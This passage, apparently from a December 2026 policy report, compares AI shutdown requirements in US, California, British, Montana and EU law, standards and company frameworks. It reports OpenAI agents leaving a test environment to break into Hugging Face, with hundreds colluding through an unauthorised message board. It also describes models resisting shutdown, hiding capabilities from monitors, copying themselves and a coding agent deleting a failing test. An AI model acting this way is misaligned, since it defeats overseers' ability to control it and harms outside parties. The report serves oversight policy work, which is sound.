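- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The ability to suspend a single account is useful because many incidents will involve one customer. It applies to accounts that either the company or the Secretary identifies as risky, and the risk can be as small as a breach of the terms of service. The list does not include training, so a company would need to be able to halt a training run only if "shut down" covers it, and the bill does not define the term.

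The Secretary would only have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", although the bill's section title includes the phrase. The suggested measures are slowing the model or reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. A rule that required only the four abilities would comply with the statute, as long as the Secretary had considered the rest.

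### Incidents, orders and appeals

The federal government could order action only after the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down, and conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

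Loss of control has the lowest threshold of these, although it sounds like the gravest. It means that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The examples given are serious, such as a model obtaining its own weights or changing its safety restrictions without permission, but they do not limit the definition. Read literally, it also covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the power to issue orders as one for serious incidents, but the drafters relied mostly on a clause requiring the government's response to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident to set that limit.

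The Secretary could use this power only after an incident had happened, so a credible warning alone would not be enough. The power probably would not have authorised the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, because the government acted on what the models could do rather than in response to an incident. Lieu's office has criticised the use of export law for that purpose, but it is not clear that his own bill could have been used instead.

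The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable".

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of its issue. Orders would not expire, and the bill would not require the Secretary to lift them once the danger was over. This omission is surprising, given that the June withdrawal lasted nearly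 three weeks for most users.

The bill sets a 90-day deadline for the binding rule and a 180-day deadline for the voluntary standards, although engineers would be better served by having the standards first. The revised definitions would also be due at 90 days, so a company near the thresholds might find out that the rule applies to it on the same day it finds out what the rule requires. The Secretary could ease the problem by giving companies time to comply, but the bill does not require this. The bill requires annual updates to the rule but not to the voluntary standards.

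The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will be better placed to promote it because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair.

### Models kept inside the company, and tests that go wrong

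The bill may cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, although Broadband Breakfast reads it as applying only to systems offered to third parties. That is a natural reading of the three conditions, which all refer to "such technology", but those conditions determine which companies have the duty. The duty is to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of a covered technology depends only on the cost of computing power.

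If a company sells one frontier model and keeps a stronger one for its researchers, the public model makes it a covered entity, and the internal model then seems to be one of its covered technologies. This reading fits the wording better, and under it OpenAI would have needed the ability to stop its unreleased prototype. A company that sold nothing and kept all its models internal would have no duty, however capable they were. A sentence naming internal use would be worth adding, since the question decides whether the law applies to what may be the most dangerous models.

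The exclusion for incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" affects whether the company must report the incident within 15 days and whether the Secretary can issue an order. The company must have a shutdown capability either way.

The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. OpenAI's models had left theirs before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the exercise no longer met the definition when the intrusion happened. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running at the time. The argument for covering the incident is stronger, because the exclusion makes sense only if the test is contained. Companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that treated every instance as an emergency would discourage them from looking for it. That reason no longer applies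 once the behaviour affects somebody outside the test. A short exception to the exclusion, for tests that reach outside systems, would settle the matter.

### Other bills in Congress

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler and would leave activation to the companies. According to Anews, he told the Senate that it would apply to anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States. Under that description, it would not cover a model that its developer never sells. He also did not specify to the Senate how quickly the switch must work or how anyone would test it. After Paul blocked the Senate bill on 16 September, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

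Letting companies decide when to shut down their models avoids giving a government official power over a whole industry. It also leaves the decision with the people who would lose money from a shutdown. The bill would be useful mainly where a company wants to stop its model but otherwise couldn't.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it would allow action before any harm had occurred. It would also create an office in the Department of Commerce to license outside organisations that assess AI companies.

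The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Shutdown is not on that list, so a state might still be able to require a shutdown capability. But it might not be able to require an outside audit of that capability, which would make the requirement much less useful. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A week later, the bill text had not been published. Lieu says he would also oppose federal rules that prevented states from going further.

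The Stop Rogue AI Act would first have NIST develop standards and guidelines for finding AI agents on an organisation's network, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. The organisation should be able to revoke an agent's access "at any time", according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the bill on 9 September, and ITPro dates its introduction to 15 September.

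This stop would protect the company whose network an agent has entered while leaving the model running for everyone else. It is the more practical control for most businesses, since they cannot order a developer to shut down a model. The guidance would generally be voluntary for private organisations, but the government would in effect enforce the standard through its purchasing, because federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

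Several of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Gottheimer's office lists Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, and Infoblox, which sells services based on the internet's domain name system. Infoblox praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system. The technical case may still be sound, but NIST would need to hear from companies that would have to buy the products as well as those that sell them.

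### California's second attempt

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, bound state agencies but placed no duty on AI companies. The order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, CalMatters reported. Newsom asked for a way to require a kill switch and to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Many of the summer's break-ins fell below the reporting threshold in the existing law, SB 53.

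Under the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, developers would draw up containment protocols with their cloud providers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test them periodically, including by checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

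This proposal fits the engineering better than any of the federal bills. It lists training and agents separately and includes the cloud companies whose help a developer needs. The Governor of California says the proposed rules would apply "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", so they should also cover models that a company never releases. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

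Under California's proposal, the developer would be responsible for acting first. State officials could step in if the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

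Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and revise its safety guidance. These provisions close two gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not allow an order based on a threat alone and has no rule for ending an order. But compelling proof that a catastrophe is imminent may not exist until very little time is left, and the state would depend on the company's logs to find it. To get the information sooner, California would cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

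The state would also write the baseline standards, drawing on national and international ones, and independent verification organisations would turn them into test procedures. Newsom signed SB 813, which covers such organisations, in September. His order told agencies to speed up the implementation of SB 813 and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The verification organisations have no shutdown standard to test against.

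None of the recommendations binds a company yet. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, CalMatters reported. The hardest drafting choices are still open, especially how large a developer must be to be covered and how quickly it must stop. Wiener will not be in the legislature to make those choices because voters have elected him to Congress, where he has promised to introduce an AI safety bill.

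### Britain and Montana

The British proposal is Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres, which explains why an amendment about switching off AI appeared there. The amendment would cover data centres as well as models.

An order to close a large data centre would be much less targeted than an order to shut down a model, because it would also stop everything else running there, which could include hospital records and payroll systems. It might also fail to stop the model, since developers can serve British users from other countries. An order to the developer avoids both problems, but Britain would have less power over an American company than over a data centre in Britain. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch.

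Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly limits the state's power to restrict private computing. As introduced, it would also have required organisations using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or water system, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.

Legislators removed that duty before the governor signed the bill. The Act requires the organisation to adopt a reasonable risk management policy after it deploys the system. The policy must take account of NIST's AI risk management framework, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also suffices.

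The original wording was vague about time, but it described a safe state more clearly than any of the later texts. It applied only to the AI's control of the power plant, so the model could keep running elsewhere, and it specified what should take over. The replacement refers to existing documents and is easier to comply with, since an operator could do so by writing a sensible policy without showing that staff could take back control of the plant.

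### The texts side by side

| Text | Who has the duty | What must stop | How fast | Who may order it | Standard named | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controls | "Promptly" | The developer | None for shutdown; developers consider outside guidance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
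| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Companies offering models above $100 million in computing, with $500 million in revenue | Inference, user access, single accounts, and the technology as a whole | No fixed limit | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Voluntary federal standards, due at 180 days | In House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | The model | No limit announced | The company | None announced | Blocked in the Senate; House bill introduced |
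| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | AI developers, by revenue and resources | A company's AI development | No limit announced | The Secretary of Commerce | None announced for shutdown | Introduced in the House; revision under way |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | An agent's access and actions | "At any time" | The organisation using the network | NIST standards, not yet written | Introduced in the House |
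| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California | Major developers | Training, agents and access | State orders take effect immediately | The company, or the state if the company fails to act | State standards based on national and international ones | Recommendations; bills possible from 7 December |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Britain | Data centres and AI companies | Data centres and models | No limit reported | The government | None reported | Proposed; government rejects a kill switch |
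| Right to Compute Act, Montana | Organisations using AI to control critical infrastructure | Nothing; legislators removed the duty | None | Nobody | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or similar | In force |

The requirements in the speed column are the weakest. The AI Kill Switch Act sets deadlines for reporting an incident, appealing an order, deciding the appeal and going to court, but none for stopping the model. California's proposal that an order take effect immediately establishes when the duty to comply begins, but not when an engineer must have finished the shutdown.

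In the June withdrawal, one user still had Fable 5 more than three and a half hours after the written order. Under a duty to act "promptly" or "as soon as practicable", the company could argue that it needed time to interpret an unexpected order and coordinate with several cloud providers. An official could reply that the company had been on notice since the government's phone call early that afternoon. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act contains a rule that would settle the dispute.

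A technical standard could set the missing limit, perhaps with one for closing access and another for stopping the last instance. Of these texts, only Montana's names existing standards, and it is also the only one that has dropped its shutdown requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems, but it too still lacks a standard.

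## How standards bodies and AI companies define shutdown

The documents that offer engineers guidance on stopping an AI system describe different things. NIST's guidance covers deactivating a system or terminating an agent. International standards define what it takes to control a system, and a standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, covers systems that fail safely. AI companies' policies deal mostly with whether to release a model. A company could follow nearly all of these documents and still be unable to stop every running copy of its model.

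### NIST: from deactivating systems to terminating agents

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from January 2023, is a voluntary set of numbered outcomes for organisations to achieve. MANAGE 2.4 is the closest to a shutdown provision. According to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, an organisation should have mechanisms, and people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

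An organisation can supersede an AI system without stopping it, because superseding means bypassing. A hospital that told its doctors to ignore a model's advice would have superseded the model, even if it kept running. The trigger is also a poor fit for some emergencies. The US government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn in June because of its hacking abilities, but a model that is good at hacking may be performing as its developer intended.

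MANAGE 2.4 has no test or threshold. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, says that NIST's companion Playbook suggests applying "protocols, resources, and metrics" to these decisions. Organisations have to choose the metrics themselves, and NIST says they may use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. NIST is revising the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, where a definition of a safe state would be especially useful.

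NIST has been more specific about agents. On 16 October 2026, twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

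The practices centre on control incidents, which the agencies define as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition is narrower than "loss of control" in the AI Kill Switch Act, which could cover almost any unintended goal. But it leaves out an agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, because the agencies count the attacker's command as an instruction, even though the operator would need to stop that agent just as urgently.

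Companies should build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity and run drills for control incidents. When an incident happens, they should automatically shut down the affected trajectories (the agents' runs through their tasks) and pause similar agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They should also revoke the credentials that the agents obtained and remove any hidden routes back in. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the shutdown policy should also cover failures of the monitoring system. This is sensible because an operator who can't see what an agent is doing has little basis for letting it continue.

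Before restarting, the company should check that the shutdown mechanisms work. If the incident happened during training, the company should also recover in a way that does not make bad behaviour harder to detect later. A model that scores badly whenever someone stops it could learn to hide the behaviour that made them stop it.

These practices come closest to a technical description of shutdown for frontier AI, and they apply before a model's release, a stage that most shutdown bills handle poorly. However, they set no time limit. "Rapidly" is no more precise than the "promptly" of SB 1047, and a company could take six hours to stop its agents in a drill and still have followed the advice. The practices are also of limited help to outsiders. The security executive Ariel Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims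 exposed. Hugging Face, for example, could block OpenAI's agents on its own side but could not switch them off.

The document states that it is not legal guidance, but National Law Review expects its practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A court could use them this way without a new statute, as in the tugboat case. A company that had never run a shutdown drill would then have to explain why it had not followed the advice of three federal agencies.

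NIST's other recent work on agents is about access. In February it launched a programme to encourage "industry-led" agent standards, open-source protocols and research on security and identity, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In October it published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Each agent should have its own identity, its access should be temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards do not yet meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

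Revoking an agent's access limits the damage the agent can do but leaves it running. Revoking access is also the main control in the Stop Rogue AI Act.

NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. A possible second part would deal with misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agents might fail faster than people can react. If they are right, some shutdowns will have to start automatically, and a standard would need to cover both false and slow activations.

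### Controllability in the international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how an AI system functions. Intervening could mean shutting the system down, but it could also mean correcting or slowing it. Because its purpose is to define terms, the standard has no test for whether an intervention works.

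Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a system is controllable if it can represent its state to whoever is controlling it and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. For a hosted model, the first condition requires a reliable count of running instances, and the second requires commands that stop them. If a control panel shows the model as stopped while it still answers requests in one region, the system fails the first condition, even if the commands worked everywhere else.

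The specification also treats the controls as a separate system from the AI, as a shutdown law would need to.

It defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one, so an operator who does not know whether the last instance has stopped must treat the system as unsafe. A regulator could usefully adopt this rule because it makes the company responsible for finding out.

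The specification also defines an out-of-control state, in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The causes it lists include communication failures, defects, limited resources and security problems. The list does not include a model deceiving its operators after it receives an instruction, but it is open-ended and a committee could add this.

Unlike the vocabulary, TS 8200 has clauses on testing controllability, with example forms for recording the results. But it applies to all automated AI systems, and its introduction says only that control should ideally be transferred within "reasonable" limits of time, energy and complexity. A reasonable time for a warehouse robot could be far too long for a model attacking a bank. An engineer could use the specification to structure a shutdown test, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

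It is also a technical specification (the "TS" in its number), which has a weaker status than a full international standard. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when members are not ready to agree on a full standard. Committees normally review them within three years, so this one is due for review by April 2027. The review would be a good opportunity to add a part on frontier models.

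### A management certificate and a fail-safe design

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, risk assessments, plans for addressing the risks, and internal audits. The standard is attractive to legislators because an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. Montana's Right to Compute Act already names it.

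The certificate is evidence of how an organisation manages its AI systems. Any shutdown plan needs an inventory of those systems, and NIST has matched its own framework's call for one to the standard's guidance on documenting data, tools and computing resources. But the standard does not set a time limit for stopping a model or a test of whether it has stopped. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a developer could have its customer service certified and leave out the cluster where researchers run unreleased models.

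IEEE 7009, an active, voluntary standard, provides methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (IEEE, 2024). A fail-safe system reaches a safe condition when something in it breaks, as when a drone lands after losing its radio link.

StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes the drafters' original plan for procedures to test and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The IEEE's summary of the finished standard no longer mentions the scale. Even a good scale would miss part of the problem with frontier models. OpenAI's agents were working very well when they broke into Hugging Face, so a mechanism that waits for a fault might never have activated. In November 2024 the IEEE authorised the same working group to start a follow-on project.

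### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks, which still govern decisions about new models, but did not require a company to show that it could stop a model already in use.

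A company can keep a promise not to deploy a model just by not releasing it. To withdraw a deployed model, it needs the authority to do so and a working gateway to cut off access. To stop every running instance, it also needs an inventory of those instances, control over the machines they run on, and practice in shutting them down. Public commitments give the most detail about not deploying models and the least about practicing shutdowns.

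Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic would "de-deploy" a dangerous model it could not make safe enough and replace it with a less capable one. In some circumstances it would also delete the model's weights, which would hinder an investigation. Since February 2026 the company has also had a public roadmap of safety goals, and it publishes regular risk reports.

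Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers unreleased models and describes a review before a model is deployed internally. The controls it lists for internal use include monitoring after the fact, isolated environments and classifiers that block particular actions. These may make a shutdown less necessary, but monitoring after the fact is too slow to trigger one, and an agent can keep working after a classifier blocks one of its actions.

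Anthropic's roadmap set a measurable goal: to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that matched or beat all the participants in its bug-bounty programme at finding ways round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the system in October. Anthropic could set a similar goal for shutdown, such as stopping every instance of a model within a stated number of minutes.

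In November, Anthropic's chief executive said the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors and has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A developer also has to be able to stop the model once it is running.

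OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, such as hacking. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it would halt development until it had specified them. This commitment covers training, unlike many others, but it concerns whether to continue development and sets no time limit for stopping. After the July intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype, so it evidently could withdraw an internal model, but it has not said how long that took.

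Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses more on resistance to shutdown. Its September 2025 update describes models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and extends some safety reviews to large internal deployments. A company that thinks a model might resist shutdown has a strong reason to test its external controls, but the framework does not include a timed test of them.

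None of the three companies appears to have published a maximum time for stopping all instances of a model, or the results of a drill that measured how long this takes, though they may well have run one privately. Anthropic, OpenAI and others are reportedly running scenarios of a runaway AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who decides to shut a model down, but engineers have to stop real instances to find out whether any restart.

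### Off for customers, on for staff

Suppose a company learns at 2 pm that its hosted model is dangerous, and by 2:10 pm its gateways are refusing every customer. The company announces that it has shut the model down, but an agent based on the same model is still rewriting code on the training cluster for the company's researchers and has scheduled another job for midnight.

The announcement could be fair under MANAGE 2.4, because NIST's wording allows "AI system" to mean either the customer service, which the company has deactivated, or the model wherever it runs, which it has not. A company under pressure will naturally prefer the first reading.

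Under the October practices, the company's response depends on what went wrong. If criminals were instructing the model to attack banks, there was no control incident and so no reason to stop the internal agent. If a customer's agent had started attacking banks without instructions, the company should also pause similar agents. These appear to include an internal agent based on the same model, so cutting off customers would not be enough.

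Under TS 8200, the company showed that it could control the customer service, because it used a control point, the gateway, and the service responded as instructed. Whether the whole system is in a safe state depends on the agent. If the researchers can see what the agent is doing and it is harmless, the state may be safe even though the model is still running. If nobody knows about the midnight job, the state is uncertain and therefore unsafe. Under the vocabulary standard, one could conclude only that the company had intervened.

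The company would also have kept a promise not to deploy a dangerous model, if "deploy" means offering it to customers. A framework that covers internal deployment would at least require the company to consider the agent. But the company would fail a test of whether it can stop every running instance, because it has not done so.

| Document | Date and status | Concept | Test or threshold | Is the model shut down? |
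|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | January 2023; voluntary, under revision | Superseding, disengaging or deactivating | Neither | Yes, if the "system" is the customer service |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | October 2026; voluntary | Blocking, containing or terminating agents | Drills, but no time limit | No, if a similar agent caused a control incident |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022; international standard | Ability to intervene | Neither | Undecided; the company has intervened |
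| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | April 2024; technical specification | Controllability and safe state | Testing clauses; "reasonable" time | Undecided; unsafe if the agent's state is uncertain |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023; international standard | Management of AI | Audit of the management process | Undecided; the certificate may not cover the agent |
| IEEE 7009 | July 2024; active standard | Failing safely | Methods for fail-safe design | Undecided; neither system has failed |
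| Seoul commitments | May 2024; voluntary | Not developing or deploying | Risk thresholds set by each company | Undecided; no duty to stop running copies |
| Company frameworks | 2025 and 2026; voluntary | Safeguards, restraint and withdrawal | No published stopping time | Withdrawn from customers, but still running |

The California and federal texts are clearer than most of these documents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have ended users' access but not stopped inference, which the bill lists separately. It would not have achieved a "full shutdown" under SB 1047.

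If the model itself is dangerous, the internal agent may be the most important copy to stop, because it works close to the company's code and possibly the model's weights. A standard could avoid the confusion by defining withdrawal and full stop separately and requiring companies to state which they have achieved.

Developers normally use a new model themselves before releasing it. CNA reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. That delay would still allow limited use by staff.

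People outside the standards bodies have begun to propose tests that would detect an agent whose work continues after it is told to stop. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests withdrawing a test agent's permission halfway through a set of harmless changes, then having an independent person check whether any queued or delegated work continued. He does not consider a green light on a dashboard sufficient evidence that the work has stopped.

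Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a similar "stand-down drill" for teams of agents. The July intrusion is a good reason to test agents together. According to METR's investigation, which the article cites, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack. A drill that stopped one agent at a time would not have shown whether the others could continue its work.

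### How committees write a standard, and who is on them

International standards depend on consensus, which means that no important group maintains its opposition to a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. A national standards body usually proposes a project, and the committee's members vote on whether to accept it. A working group of experts then writes drafts, the national bodies comment, and the group revises until the members are ready to vote on a final text. Each country has one vote, regardless of the size of its AI industry.

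ISO normally allows between 18 months and three years to develop a standard. A technical specification can be faster because it skips the widest round of consultation. ISO/IEC circulated a late draft of TS 8200 at the end of 2023 and published it in April 2024.

IEEE 7009 took far longer. The IEEE authorised the project on 15 June 2017 and published the standard in July 2024. Three days before the authorisation, Google researchers had posted the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Over those seven years, language models went from a research topic to products with hundreds of millions of users. A shutdown standard that started now and took as long would appear in late 2033.

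Guidance can come out much faster when it doesn't need consensus. Three agencies wrote the October practices with feedback from a task group in NIST's industry consortium, and the practices came out five months after NIST's workshop on AI incidents. But companies that have not agreed to a text may find it unworkable, and other countries have no particular reason to adopt it.

Each national body has a right to sit on any ISO committee that interests it and nominates its own experts. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat for the AI committee. Britain takes part through a committee called ART/1, whose member organisations are listed in a document available from its manager on request, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the British edition of the vocabulary standard.

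Critics complain that industry dominates these committees. Experts usually need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings, which a large technology company can afford more easily than a charity or a university department. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that just over half the members of the European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The public also has to pay to read many of the published standards, such as ISO/IEC TS 8200, which costs 159 Swiss francs.

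Defenders of company participation in standards committees argue that the people who run large AI services know how to stop them, and that a committee without them would write tests nobody could perform. Consensus rules and national voting also limit any one company's influence. Manufacturers' engineers have helped write strict standards before, including ISO 13850 on emergency stops and IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines.

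The reply is convincing about methods, because few people outside the companies and their cloud providers could write a reliable procedure for finding every instance of a model. It is weaker about the time limit. A developer that had to shut a model down within five minutes would pay for the extra engineering and drills, while much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Its engineers have an honest reason to warn against an impossible limit, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer the word "reasonable", and outsiders would struggle to tell which was motivating them.

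A legislature or agency could reduce the conflict by setting the time limit itself and leaving the test procedure to the committee. The European Union wrote the legal duty first and then asked its standards bodies for the detail, but it did not set a time limit.

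## The European Union's stop-button rule and its late standard

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a duty to let people stop certain AI systems. A European standard explaining how to meet that duty was due by April 2025. As of December 2026, the standard is still a draft, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What Article 14 requires

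Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems while the systems are in use. Under paragraph 4(e), the people responsible for oversight must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The clause mentions a button but accepts any similar procedure, so it is a functional requirement. It also requires the system to halt in a safe state, whereas SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act treat disruption as something to take into account. Suppose a company uses AI to rank 1,000 job applications and a recruiter stops it after 600. If the company's software automatically rejects anyone without a ranking, the stop causes 400 people to be rejected. In a safe state, those applications would be queued for a person to read. For AI that controls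 a water company's pumps, the safe state might be the last settings an engineer approved.

The wording of Article 14 leaves companies a lot of room. It sets no time limit, and staff must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The supplier can build the control into the system, where that is technically feasible, or specify a measure for the customer to put in place. Because the clause requires the ability to "intervene" or "interrupt", a supplier could also argue that a way to correct the system is enough, without a way to stop it. That argument looks weak for the pumps but might be reasonable for software that only gives advice.

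Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Articles 16 and 26, in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), make the provider responsible for the system's compliance and require the deployer, the organisation using it, to assign oversight to competent people. The deployer must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, as the German engineering association VDE points out. In the pump example, the provider must supply a working stop, and the water company must employ someone who knows when to use it.

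Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, even if a human is involved. Agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a stop that halted only one of them would probably not comply.

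Being powerful does not by itself make a frontier model a high-risk system. If the pump controller relies on a hosted model, the engineer's stop button disconnects the pumps, but the model keeps running for its other users. Article 14 would not have helped with OpenAI's research prototype in July either, because the Act mostly excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market.

### Powers over general-purpose models

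A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including frontier models, and does not require a stop control. Under Article 93, however, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply.

It is also unclear what a withdrawal would involve. The Act defines recalling an AI *system* to include disabling its use, but it has no matching definition for a *model*. A developer could presumably comply by cutting off its European customers while keeping the model running elsewhere, including for its own staff.

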